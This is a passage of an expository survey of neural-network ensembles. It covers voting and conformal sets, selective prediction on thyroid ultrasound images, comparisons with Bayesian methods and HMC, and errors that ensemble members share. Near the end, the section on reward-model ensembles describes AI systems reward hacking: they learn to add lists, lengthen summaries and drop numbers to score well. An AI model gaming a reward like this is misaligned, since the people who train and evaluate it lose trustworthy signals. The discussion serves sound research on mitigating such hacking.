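- Drawing the threshold at random between one half and one, instead of fixing it at one half, never makes the merged set larger and leaves the 80% guarantee intact.

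With fresh labelled data, conformal prediction can also be applied to the merging step, scoring each label by the fraction of sets that omit it. This restores the 90% guarantee. If the networks' probabilities are available, averaging them and building a single conformal set is simpler.

### Abstaining when the members disagree

An ensemble can also use selective prediction, declining to answer difficult inputs and passing them to a person. Ensemble A, the earlier example of five networks, has an error of 4.7% when it answers every input. If it answers only when the vote is unanimous, it covers 75% of inputs with an error of 0.2%. If it also answers after a 4-to-1 vote, it covers 94% with an error of 2.0%.

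Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tested the idea on 5,000 images of thyroid lumps, 3,574 of them malignant. They trained five networks from different random starts and recalibrated each on held-out images. An image went to a radiologist if the networks disagreed too much, as measured by mutual information, or if their average probability of cancer was intermediate. Otherwise, the system suggested against a needle biopsy when the average was low and recommended one when it was high.

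The system sent 31% of images for review, recommended a biopsy for 60% and recommended no biopsy for 9%. Of the 443 images in the no-biopsy group, 14 were malignant. These were 0.4% of all malignant images, and another 20% of malignant images went to review. The average forecast had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.4%.

The variance of the networks' probabilities and the highest average probability both ranked errors better than mutual information, which measures disagreement. When all five networks give a hard image a probability near one half, mutual information misses it, but the rule for intermediate probabilities catches it.

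How often a biopsy recommendation is correct also depends on how common cancer is. Sadib and colleagues calculated that 95% of the images recommended for biopsy would be malignant if 70% of all images were malignant, but only 29% if 5% were. On 614 images from another collection, with all settings unchanged, the ECE rose to 19% and the system sent 84% of them for review.

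## How do voting ensembles compare with Bayesian neural networks?

If the members of an ensemble were random draws from the posterior, their vote share would estimate the posterior vote probability. A Bayesian neural network should supply such draws, because it has a posterior distribution over its weights instead of single values, but that distribution is hard to compute. For one setting of the weights, multiplying the prior by the likelihood takes a single pass through the training data. Turning the product into a probability requires dividing it by $p(D)$, its total over every possible setting, and no practical formula gives that total for a neural network. Trying every setting is infeasible, because even with only two candidate values per weight, a network of 850 weights has about $10^{256}$ settings.

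### Approximating the posterior

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$ and adjusts $q$ to bring it as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\operatorname{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\bigr)=\operatorname{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)-\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid w)]+\log p(D)$$

The unknown $p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, so we only need to minimize the other two terms. One keeps $q$ near the prior, and the other favors weights that fit the data. In the usual "mean-field" version, every weight has its own independent bell curve, which doubles the number of parameters to learn. The divergence barely penalizes a $q$ that misses part of the posterior. If the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks, matching just one of them gives a divergence of only $\log 2$, or 0.69. A bell-curve $q$ therefore tends to settle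 around a single solution.

The Laplace approximation takes an ordinary trained network and measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its weights. It then centres a bell curve on those weights, narrow in the directions where the loss rises fast and wide where it is flat. This needs no retraining, but calculating the curvature of a large network takes a lot of computation, so people often apply the method only to the last layer.

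Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples without assuming a shape for the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is minus the log posterior, and repeats three steps:

1. Give the ball a random push.
2. Follow its motion in many small steps, each of which requires the slope of the landscape over the whole training set.
3. Move to the end point or stay put, with a probability that corrects for the errors of taking finite steps.

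Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, but this takes a great deal of computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports using about 70,000 small steps per sample for an image classifier. Faster samplers estimate the gradient from small batches of examples and skip HMC's accept-or-reject correction, which biases their samples.

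### Are ensembles Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov argue most strongly for a Bayesian reading of ensembles in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2021). The posterior predictive is an integral over millions of dimensions, but in practice people can evaluate the integrand at only perhaps 10 to 100 points. Good points have high posterior probability and give different predictions from one another. Training from random starts usually finds such points, because each run ends in a different basin, a region of weight space where training descends to the same solution. Samples from a single bell curve around one solution give nearly the same predictions, so extra samples add little.

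One experiment compared ensembles with variational inference on a simple regression problem, using 10 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo chains of 500 samples each as the reference. Adding networks to an ensemble, up to 50, brought its predictions much closer to the reference. Adding samples from variational inference hardly helped, and its predictions were overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data.

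Wilson and Izmailov concede that ensemble members need not be posterior samples. They think exact samples could even be a poor choice for an ensemble of only a few networks, since some would be redundant. This is a reasonable defence of the averaged forecast but a weaker one of the vote share, which depends on how often each kind of network appears.

Training from random starts need not reach solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one basin holds 90% of the posterior probability and its networks give class A a probability of 0.8, while a second basin holds the other 10% and its networks give A a probability of 0.3. The posterior probability that a network votes for A is 0.9, and the posterior predictive probability of A is 0.75. If random starts lead to each basin equally often, the ensemble's vote share for A approaches 0.5 and its mean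 probability approaches 0.55 as networks are added.

An ensemble member is also not a typical draw from the posterior within its basin. Training with weight decay pulls any weight that has no effect on the training loss to zero, whereas under the posterior that weight keeps the full spread of the prior. Izmailov and colleagues found that the posterior spread was close to the prior's for most weights in their networks.

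Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, compared an ensemble's probabilities with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on three small problems with two input features. They used 1,024 networks with two hidden layers of 10 units, enough networks to make the sampling error small. The total variation distance between the ensemble's probabilities and HMC's was 1.2% to 2.8% near the training data, and 4.4% to 7.5% over a square ten times as wide.

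### Training ensembles to match the posterior

Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, change one term of the training loss. Instead of pulling every member's weights towards zero, an anchored ensemble pulls member $j$ towards its own random point $a_j$, drawn from the prior before training:

$$L_j(w)=-\log p(D\mid w)+\frac{\lVert w-a_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

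Pearce and colleagues prove that anchors with the right spread produce exact posterior draws if the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian as functions of the weights. That spread depends on how tightly the data constrain the weights, which is unknown for a neural network, so in practice they draw the anchors from the prior.

A network with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data alone would give a variance of one third, so the posterior variance is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The trained weight moves by a quarter of any shift in its anchor. Anchors with variance 4 would give the trained weights the posterior variance, but anchors drawn from the prior give them a variance of only 1/16. If the posterior mean is 0.5 and the weight's sign decides the class, the posterior vote probability of the positive class is 0.84. The vote share of the ensemble anchored to prior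 draws approaches 0.98 as members are added. An ordinary ensemble votes unanimously, because this loss has a single minimum and every member reaches it.

Pearce and colleagues prove that, in the Gaussian setting, anchors drawn from the prior give the correct mean but generally too little variance. The variance is exact for weights that the data leave unconstrained. It is also exact for weights that can compensate for one another perfectly, such as two weights that matter only through their sum, if the data fix that sum precisely. They argue that large networks partly meet these conditions. But a neural network's posterior is not Gaussian, so the theorem motivates using the method on networks without guaranteeing that it matches the posterior.

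Repulsive ensembles, which D'Angelo and Fortuin proposed in 2021, push members apart during training. Each member $w_i$ moves in the direction

$$\nabla\log p(w_i\mid D)-\nabla\log\hat q(w_i)$$

where $\hat q$ is a smoothed estimate of how densely the members populate that part of the space. If the members are already spread like the posterior, the two terms cancel and the members stop moving. The argument requires a very large number of members, because five points say almost nothing about a density in a million dimensions. Pushing weights apart also does not ensure different predictions, since two members may differ only in the order of their hidden units. Repelling the members' outputs avoids that problem.

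Balabanov and colleagues derive a similar repulsion from variational inference. They describe a deep ensemble as a mixture of $K$ very narrow bell curves, one around each trained network. Minimizing the divergence between this mixture and the Bayesian posterior is then the same as training each network separately with weight decay, except for a repulsive term that is nearly zero unless the curves overlap. For two members ten widths apart, they bound this term at about 0.000004.

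By the same formula, ensembling $K$ well-separated networks lowers the divergence by $\log K$, which is 3.9 for 50 networks. For a network with a million weights, a prior variance of 1 and curves of width 0.001, the narrowness of the curves alone adds about 6.4 million. By this measure, an ensemble of 50 is hardly closer to the posterior than one network. Its predictions can still be much better, and this account explains little of that improvement.

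Gillis and Trappenberg credit Wild and others (2023) with a more rigorous link between ensembles and Bayesian neural networks. Wild and others follow a distribution of networks through training instead of a handful of members. When networks move smoothly downhill, the distribution concentrates on the low points of the loss, and each point's share is the probability of starting in its basin. If every step also includes random noise of the right size, the distribution converges to the posterior instead. These results assume an unlimited number of networks and unlimited training time, and a network can take extremely long to cross from one basin to another. The noise-free case makes precise the objection that an ordinary ensemble's vote shares reflect the starting distribution.

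### The comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC as a reference, at a scale they consider impractical for normal use. They trained a 20-layer image classifier on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. They left out the usual random distortions of the images because these would leave the likelihood without a clear meaning. Three chains with different starts each produced 240 samples after the first 50 were discarded. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million epochs, or passes through the training set, compared with 500 epochs for an ordinary network and 25,000 for an ensemble of 50.

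Nobody can prove that such chains have reached the whole posterior, but one can check whether they agree. A standard diagnostic showed no sign of disagreement between chains for 91% of the predicted probabilities, although some individual weights differed greatly. For the same amount of computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. This complicates the picture of isolated basins, because a single connected region seems to contain networks that give quite different answers. A bell curve therefore probably misses much of the variety even within the region it covers.

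The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation, on ordinary test images and on images that the CIFAR-10-C benchmark corrupts with noise, blur and similar effects. The distance is the total variation distance between the averaged forecasts. The last row compares one HMC chain with the other two, which shows how close a very good approximation could come.

| Method | Accuracy | Same answer as HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted | Same answer, corrupted |
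|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Basic small-batch sampler | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Closest small-batch sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 80.9% |
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 86.0% |

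The ensemble's averaged forecasts are clearly closer to HMC's than those of variational inference are, and about as close as those of a basic sampler that people do call Bayesian. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's complaint about which methods get called Bayesian. The ensemble's forecasts still differ from HMC's, and the comparison does not cover vote shares.

For some test images, successive HMC samples swung between giving the true label a probability near 1 and one near 0. On those images, the posterior vote probability is therefore close to the posterior predictive.

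Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the more faithful method, was better calibrated than deep ensembles on CIFAR-100 but worse on CIFAR-10. Balabanov and colleagues computed the expected calibration error (ECE) of the published HMC samples and of ensembles they trained themselves, each with 50 networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10, HMC had an ECE of 5.9% and the deep ensemble 2.8%, although HMC was more accurate (90.7% against 88.8%) and had the lower negative log-likelihood (0.307 against 0.339). On CIFAR-100, HMC had an ECE of 13.1% and the ensemble 15.7%. Izmailov and colleagues found that every method except the single network was underconfident on CIFAR-10.

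This should not be surprising. The posterior is guaranteed to be calibrated here only if the labels of the photographs come from a network with weights drawn at random from a bell curve, and there is no reason to think they do.

Balabanov and colleagues also trained 50 networks with dropout and used one random subnetwork from each. This ensemble gave the same answer as HMC on 94.1% of test images, compared with 92.5% for the ordinary ensemble. The researchers had chosen the dropout rate to match HMC, so the tuning explains part of the agreement. The ECE rose to 5.7%, almost the same as HMC's.

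On corrupted images, HMC was worse than every alternative in the table, including the single network, with an ECE of 7.9% against 4.2% for the deep ensemble. A likely explanation is that the training data leave some weights unconstrained. If a pixel is black in every training image, weight decay removes its influence from an ordinary network, but posterior draws keep random weights for it, so noise in that pixel at test time changes their predictions. Natural photographs have few such pixels, but some combinations of neighbouring pixels barely vary, so the same problem can arise. An anchored ensemble would share this weakness because its unconstrained weights stay at their anchors.

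Sharpening the posterior by raising it to a power above one made HMC more robust to noise. Wenzel and others argued in 2020 that Bayesian networks need such sharpening even on ordinary data. Izmailov and colleagues attribute that finding largely to training on randomly distorted images. Without the distortions, the unmodified posterior gave the best accuracy and likelihood on film reviews.

### Faster samplers that start from an ensemble

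Newer methods start from a deep ensemble and sample around each member. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) trains several networks and starts a sampler from each. The sampler moves through weight space at constant speed, while the slope of the posterior and random noise change its direction. Exact simulation would conserve a quantity called energy, so changes in energy show when the steps are too large. The method leaves out HMC's correction step and relies on small steps instead. Each chain takes 60,000 steps, of which the first 50,000 only tune the sampler.

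The fixed number of steps makes the amount of computation predictable. On the largest of six regression problems, training the ensemble took 12 minutes and sampling took another 20, compared with 153 minutes for a widely used form of HMC that chooses its own path lengths. The new method's predictions were slightly better on all six problems.

It also improved on plain deep ensembles in most of the classification tests, though by varying amounts:

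| Task | Weights | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, sampled | NLL, ensemble | NLL, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7,452 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 0.179 | 0.129 |
| Clothing images | 61,706 | 91.8% | 92.5% | 0.227 | 0.216 |
| Film reviews | 68,448 | 71.8% | 71.7% | 0.544 | 0.544 |

In four of eight classification tests, a single chain started from one network had a better negative log-likelihood than the whole deep ensemble. On the digits data, the ensemble was clearly better than one chain, so neither exploring one region of weight space thoroughly nor visiting many regions once is reliably enough.

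Every step of this method uses the full training set, which rules out large datasets. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) adapt it to small batches. The randomness of the batches can replace the added noise, but it is stronger in some directions than in others, and they prove that this shifts the distribution the sampler converges to. They rescale the weights to even out the noise, which is only an approximate fix, and reject any step with an unusually large energy error. Without these rejections, the method failed on large networks.

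On CIFAR-10, with a network of 11.2 million weights, the new sampler reached 91.4% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.126, compared with 90.0% and 0.155 for a deep ensemble. (The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the forecast and the true label, so lower is better.) An older small-batch sampler did as well as the new one. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a 22-million-weight image model, the new sampler reached 77.3% and 0.311, compared with 76.9% and 0.337 for the ensemble.

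These gains are modest, and they don't show that the samples follow the posterior, because nobody has an HMC reference for networks of this size. The chains are also short and start where ordinary training ended. If they stay in their own basins, the share of votes from each basin still depends on the random starts.

### A model in which the right confidence is known

Nobody knows the true probability of a label for a photograph, so Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, analysed a synthetic two-class problem in which it is known. Each input passes through a layer of fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The labels are so noisy that even someone who knew the rule would be wrong on about 33% of inputs. Their formulas become exact as the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden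 units all grow in proportion.

They compare four sources of confidence:

- The single network uses its own output probability.
- The Laplace approximation averages over a bell curve around the single network's weights.
- Empirical Bayes averages over a posterior whose prior strength makes the training data as probable as possible.
- The Bayes-optimal classifier averages over the posterior with full knowledge of how the data arose, and is the best that anyone could do with the same features.

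With the same regularization, the error of the posterior average differed from that of the single network by only about 0.00001. Confidence differed much more. Clarté and colleagues took the inputs on which a method gives a probability of 0.75 and subtracted the average true probability from 0.75. For a single network with almost no regularization, this gap reached 0.25 at the size where the network can just fit every training example, so the average true probability on those inputs was 0.5, which is chance level.

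The single network was overconfident when its regularization was chosen to minimize error, and so was a posterior average with the same prior strength. Empirical Bayes, which chose the prior strength from the training data, had a calibration gap very close to zero at every network size. In this problem, the prior affected calibration more than averaging did.

The Laplace approximation was always less confident than the single network. This improved calibration when the network was overconfident but worsened it when the network was already calibrated, so Clarté and colleagues consider the method unreliable. Temperature scaling reduced the single network's calibration gap to about 0.1 percentage points. When the network was tuned for accuracy and then rescaled, it had the lowest error and good calibration, and its forecasts were close to the Bayes-optimal ones on individual inputs.

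A deep ensemble would approximate the Bayesian posterior poorly when only the output weights are trained, on top of a fixed random layer. With some regularization, the loss has a single minimum, so retraining the output weights from new random starts gives the same network every time. The members would vote unanimously on every input, even though the posterior over the output weights has plenty of spread. If each member had its own random layer, the votes would differ, but the differences would come from the choice of layers.

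### Cost, samples and calibration

The table lists ECE figures from Balabanov and colleagues for the 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier and, where available, training compute from Izmailov and colleagues for the same design. Because the HMC samples are public, it would take little compute to count the classes they predict and test how well hard votes from a near-exact posterior are calibrated.

| Method | What it samples | Cost | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, corrupted images |
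|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard vote of 50 networks | End points of training, each reduced to one class | 25,000 epochs | No figure | No figure |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | End points of training, with their probabilities | 25,000 epochs | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Dropout ensemble of 50 | One subnetwork from each trained network | 50 training runs, plus tuning | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | One bell curve with independent weights | 800 epochs | No figure | No figure |
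| Laplace approximation | One bell curve around a trained network | One training run, plus the curvature | No figure | No figure |
| Microcanonical Langevin ensemble | Surroundings of each trained network | Often one to two times the ensemble's training time on top, for small networks | No figure | No figure |
| HMC, averaged probabilities | The posterior, as far as the chains can reach | 60 million epochs | 5.9% | 7.9% |
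| HMC, hard vote | The same draws, each reduced to one class | 60 million epochs | No figure | No figure |

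## When do all the networks agree and still get it wrong?

Networks that share their training data, architecture and training method can also make the same mistakes. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, all the members of an ensemble may learn to rely on the grass, and a cow on a beach could get a unanimous vote for "camel". The correlated-voter calculation showed that such shared errors limit accuracy even with an unlimited number of networks. They also can't be detected from the votes, because the members agree.

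### Errors that the votes cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the problem for a panel of $J$ judges that give numerical scores, such as AI models that grade other models' answers. In a simple version, judge $j$ gives an answer the score $q+c+u_j$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $c$ is an error common to all the judges and $u_j$ is the judge's own error. If these errors are independent of one another, then

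$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error of the mean score})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, which does not depend on $c$. Suppose five judges have a shared error with variance 1 and individual errors with variance 0.1. Their disagreement is 0.08, and the error variance of their mean score is 1.02. If the two variances are swapped, disagreement rises to 0.8 and the error variance falls to 0.3, so the panel that disagrees more is much more accurate.

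No statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give an essay 8 out of 10, the essay may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all of them may overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the panel, such as an exact check of the answer. An imperfect reference isn't enough, because when it disagrees with the panel, either the reference or all the judges could be wrong. Two references with independent errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families, the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

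### Inputs unlike the training data

Shared errors matter most under distribution shift, when the data differ from the training data. In 2019, Ovadia and others compared several uncertainty methods under shift. According to *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022), deep ensembles were less overconfident than the alternatives and kept more of their accuracy and calibration. Many researchers attributed this to disagreement between members, which should grow where the training data no longer constrain their predictions.

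Abe and colleagues tested this explanation with ensembles of five networks, using ten designs for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The members disagreed more on shifted images. But among images with the same average single-network uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same for ordinary and shifted images, so it gave little warning beyond the uncertainty of the individual networks. Exact Bayesian inference on a simple problem gave extra variance on shifted inputs, which is one more reason not to treat ensemble members as posterior draws.

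They also found a close linear relationship between error on ordinary test images and error on shifted ones across 137 single CIFAR-10 networks. Ensembles fell on the same line, including those that mixed architectures. An ensemble does better than its members on shifted images, but only by as much as its lower error on ordinary images would predict.

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) trained six methods on 250 to 10,000 points from an artificial two-class problem in which the right answer is known everywhere. Each point has two features, and its class probability depends only on its distance from the centre. Four methods used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a loss designed to make uncertainty fall as data accumulate, a network with dropout at prediction time, and a network that outputs its own uncertainty. The other two were Bayesian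 methods without neural networks.

All six were fairly well calibrated where training points were plentiful. Grefsrud and colleagues then tested them at distances of 700 to 1,000, while nearly all the training points lay within 60. Both ensembles and the dropout network gave class 2 a probability of about 1. Their members almost never disagreed, except in the ordinary ensemble at one training size.

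The problem had two versions. Their formulas imply that class 2 is almost certain at these distances in the first version and almost impossible in the second. In the second version, class 2 becomes more common as the distance increases to 30, but class 1 becomes more likely again beyond about 63. A training set of 10,000 points contains, on average, fewer than one point that far out. All the members were trained on data with the same rising trend and probably extended it.

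The extension ends in near-certainty because, far enough from the data, a ReLU network's log-odds change linearly with distance. If the log-odds rise by 0.05 per unit, they gain 35 over 700 units, which puts the probability within $10^{-15}$ of 1. A second member whose log-odds rise ten times as fast gives practically the same probability, so the difference in slope can't be seen in the forecasts.

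A Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that falls back on its prior far from the data, gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty in both versions. In a wide search over network sizes and training settings, the only networks that made less extreme predictions far from the data had also learned the ordinary data badly. The test is extreme, with two features and very distant points, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

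Ensemble uncertainty can still be useful under a more realistic shift. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, trained malware detectors on one collection of Windows programs and tested them on another that consists mainly of packed malware, whose code is compressed or encrypted. Their system used a conformal test to decide which predictions to accept. Basing the test on the ensemble's uncertainty instead of a single model's probability reduced the rate of wrongly accepted predictions from 22.8% to 16%, though many confident mistakes remained.

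### Why larger networks disagree less

Disagreement also shrinks as networks grow, even with the same training data. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain why with a proof for a simplified network that predicts a number. It has $D$ hidden units with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. The network is overparameterised ($D$ exceeds the number of training examples $N$), so it can fit every example exactly. Training picks the exact fit with the smallest output weights. Each ensemble member has its own random hidden units.

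The average of infinitely many such networks equals the prediction $h_\infty(x)$ of a single network with infinitely many hidden units. The variance between members is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(h(x)\bigr)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\bigl(h(x)-h_\infty(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

It measures how far a prediction would move if the network became infinitely wide, not whether more training data would move it.

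The theorem assumes that the random units rarely take extreme values and that their outputs on the training examples are linearly independent. Smooth approximations of ReLU units meet the second condition, but exact ReLU units do not. With a small penalty $\lambda$ on the output weights, the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide network grows at most in proportion to $\lambda$. The result concerns averages and does not extend to hard votes. If most members err slightly in one direction and a few err greatly in the other, the errors can average to zero while the majority falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

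In the special case of Gaussian random features, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(h(x)\bigr)=\frac{r_\perp^2(x)\,\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1}$$

where $r_\perp^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process and $\lVert h_\infty\rVert$ measures the complexity of the fitted function. The members then disagree most where Bayesian uncertainty is highest, but the amount depends on the width. With 100 training examples, going from 200 to 1,000 hidden units cuts the variance ninefold without a single new example. With ReLU units, even the pattern was different. In a test with six training points and 200 units, the variance across inputs looked quite unlike that of the Gaussian process.

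Ordinary networks behave similarly in the experiments of Abe and colleagues. An ensemble of four 18-layer networks and one network four times as wide had nearly the same Brier score, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the shifted test set CIFAR-10.1. The two also tended to improve on a single small network on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on shifted ones. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model, because training a single network to match one is not always straightforward. Geoff Pleiss, who worked on both studies, says in *The known unknowns* (Barclay, 2024) that neural networks are "surprisingly homogenous" even when their architectures differ.

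*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes a related effect, the collapse of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose half of all trained networks give class A a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The mean is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is one bit, and the mutual information between the networks and the label is 0.53 bits. If we average the networks in random groups and treat each group as one member, the mutual information falls to 0.27 bits for groups of two and 0.05 bits for groups of ten. The total is still one bit, so with groups of ten nearly all of it now counts as aleatoric in the entropy split, although the labels are no noisier.

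Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups of one to twelve. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the mutual information between groups shrank steadily as the groups grew. It also separated these photographs from CIFAR-10 images somewhat less well.

Kirsch suspects that a wide network averages over many subnetworks internally, which would make an ensemble of wide networks an ensemble of ensembles. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Mutual information nevertheless became slightly better at separating digits from clothing images. A threshold tuned on small networks would therefore fail on large ones, even though the ranking of inputs is preserved.

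Kirsch also extracted ten subnetworks from a single wide one by training masks that switch off some of its weights. These subnetworks recovered much of the lost mutual information, but this is weak evidence about the original network because the mask training rewarded differences between the subnetworks. The extracted ensemble's total uncertainty was also worse at detecting clothing images than the single wide network's. Kirsch presents internal averaging as a hypothesis that the results support but don't prove.

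### Ensembles of reward models

Shared errors do more damage when something searches for them. A reward model is a network that learns to score an AI system's outputs from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The system is then trained to earn higher scores. Reward hacking occurs when the system finds outputs that score well without being good. An ensemble of reward models should make this harder, because a bad output must then score well on several models at once.

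*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models that shared their data and differed only in their random seeds. It used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels and reached a more mixed conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then trained each five times on the preference data, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size.

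The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues then used single reward models and ensembles of five to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the original system's. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members had different pretraining.

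Those figures may be too favourable, because the judge had learned from the same preference data as the models it judged. A separate language model that had not seen those data found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues also found five hacks that survived even in the ensembles with different pretraining:

- Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers in the preference data, whether people had preferred the answer or not. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained one.
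- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which gives a summary fewer chances to be wrong.

The reward models had learned to compare ordinary outputs. Training moved the system's outputs far from those, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same way, much like the networks in Grefsrud and colleagues' test.

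*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that maximises the reward minus a penalty $\lambda$ times the distance from the original system. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, a large enough ensemble gives the same result as the true reward, but errors that all the models share remain after averaging. For example, if 8% of the original system's answers contain lists and every reward model overrates lists by $2.4\lambda$, training multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, and about half of all answers then contain one.

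More cautious ways of combining the scores don't remove such an error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M e^{-r_m/\beta}\Bigr)$$

The formula gives the mean of the rewards when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest reward when $\beta$ is near zero. If four models give an output 2 and the fifth gives it −3, the mean is 1, the lowest reward is −3, and the formula with $\beta=1$ gives −1.4. If all five wrongly give it 2, the formula gives 2 whatever $\beta$ is.

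Afrin and Shihab also consider the effect of choosing from more answers. Suppose the judges' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. When a system submits the highest-scoring of 32 answers, they calculate that the score overstates that answer's quality by an average of at most 2.63 with one judge, 2.04 with five and 1.86 with an unlimited panel. This upper bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers.

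They also tested five real judges on mathematics problems, each with 32 answers written by a small model. The panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). No other rule for combining the scores reliably beat the plain mean. In another test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Correct answers were rare in the main test, so it could easily have missed small differences between the rules.

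### Making the members differ

If members are too alike, one response is to make them differ more. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, using different pretraining runs did this and produced the best ensembles. Each run also saw a different sample of text, but all the samples came from the same collection. Repulsive ensembles try to make members differ by pushing them apart during training.

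Pushing members apart can cost accuracy. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, split an ensemble's loss into two parts:

$$\text{ensemble loss}=\text{average loss of the members}-\text{diversity}$$

Diversity is the amount by which averaging the forecasts lowers the loss. Encouraging it helps only if diversity grows by more than the members' average loss does. In nearly 600 ensembles, encouraging diversity helped small networks but consistently hurt larger ones, such as those with 18 layers. Discouraging it did not harm the large networks and sometimes helped them.

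Abe and colleagues trace this to inputs that the networks already classify correctly and confidently, which for large networks is most inputs. If two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.99, their predictions can differ much only if one of them lowers that probability. If they move to 0.999 and 0.80, the mean falls to 0.90 and the ensemble's negative log-likelihood rises from 0.01 to 0.11. By contrast, two networks that both give the correct class 0.5 can move to 0.3 and 0.7 without changing the mean.

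Mixing architectures avoids that drawback, since each network still trains normally. Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 trained networks and found that mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones. Using more powerful networks helped far more, even though those networks disagreed less. They advise anyone who wants accuracy to ensemble the best networks available, but the votes of such an ensemble will also be the most alike.

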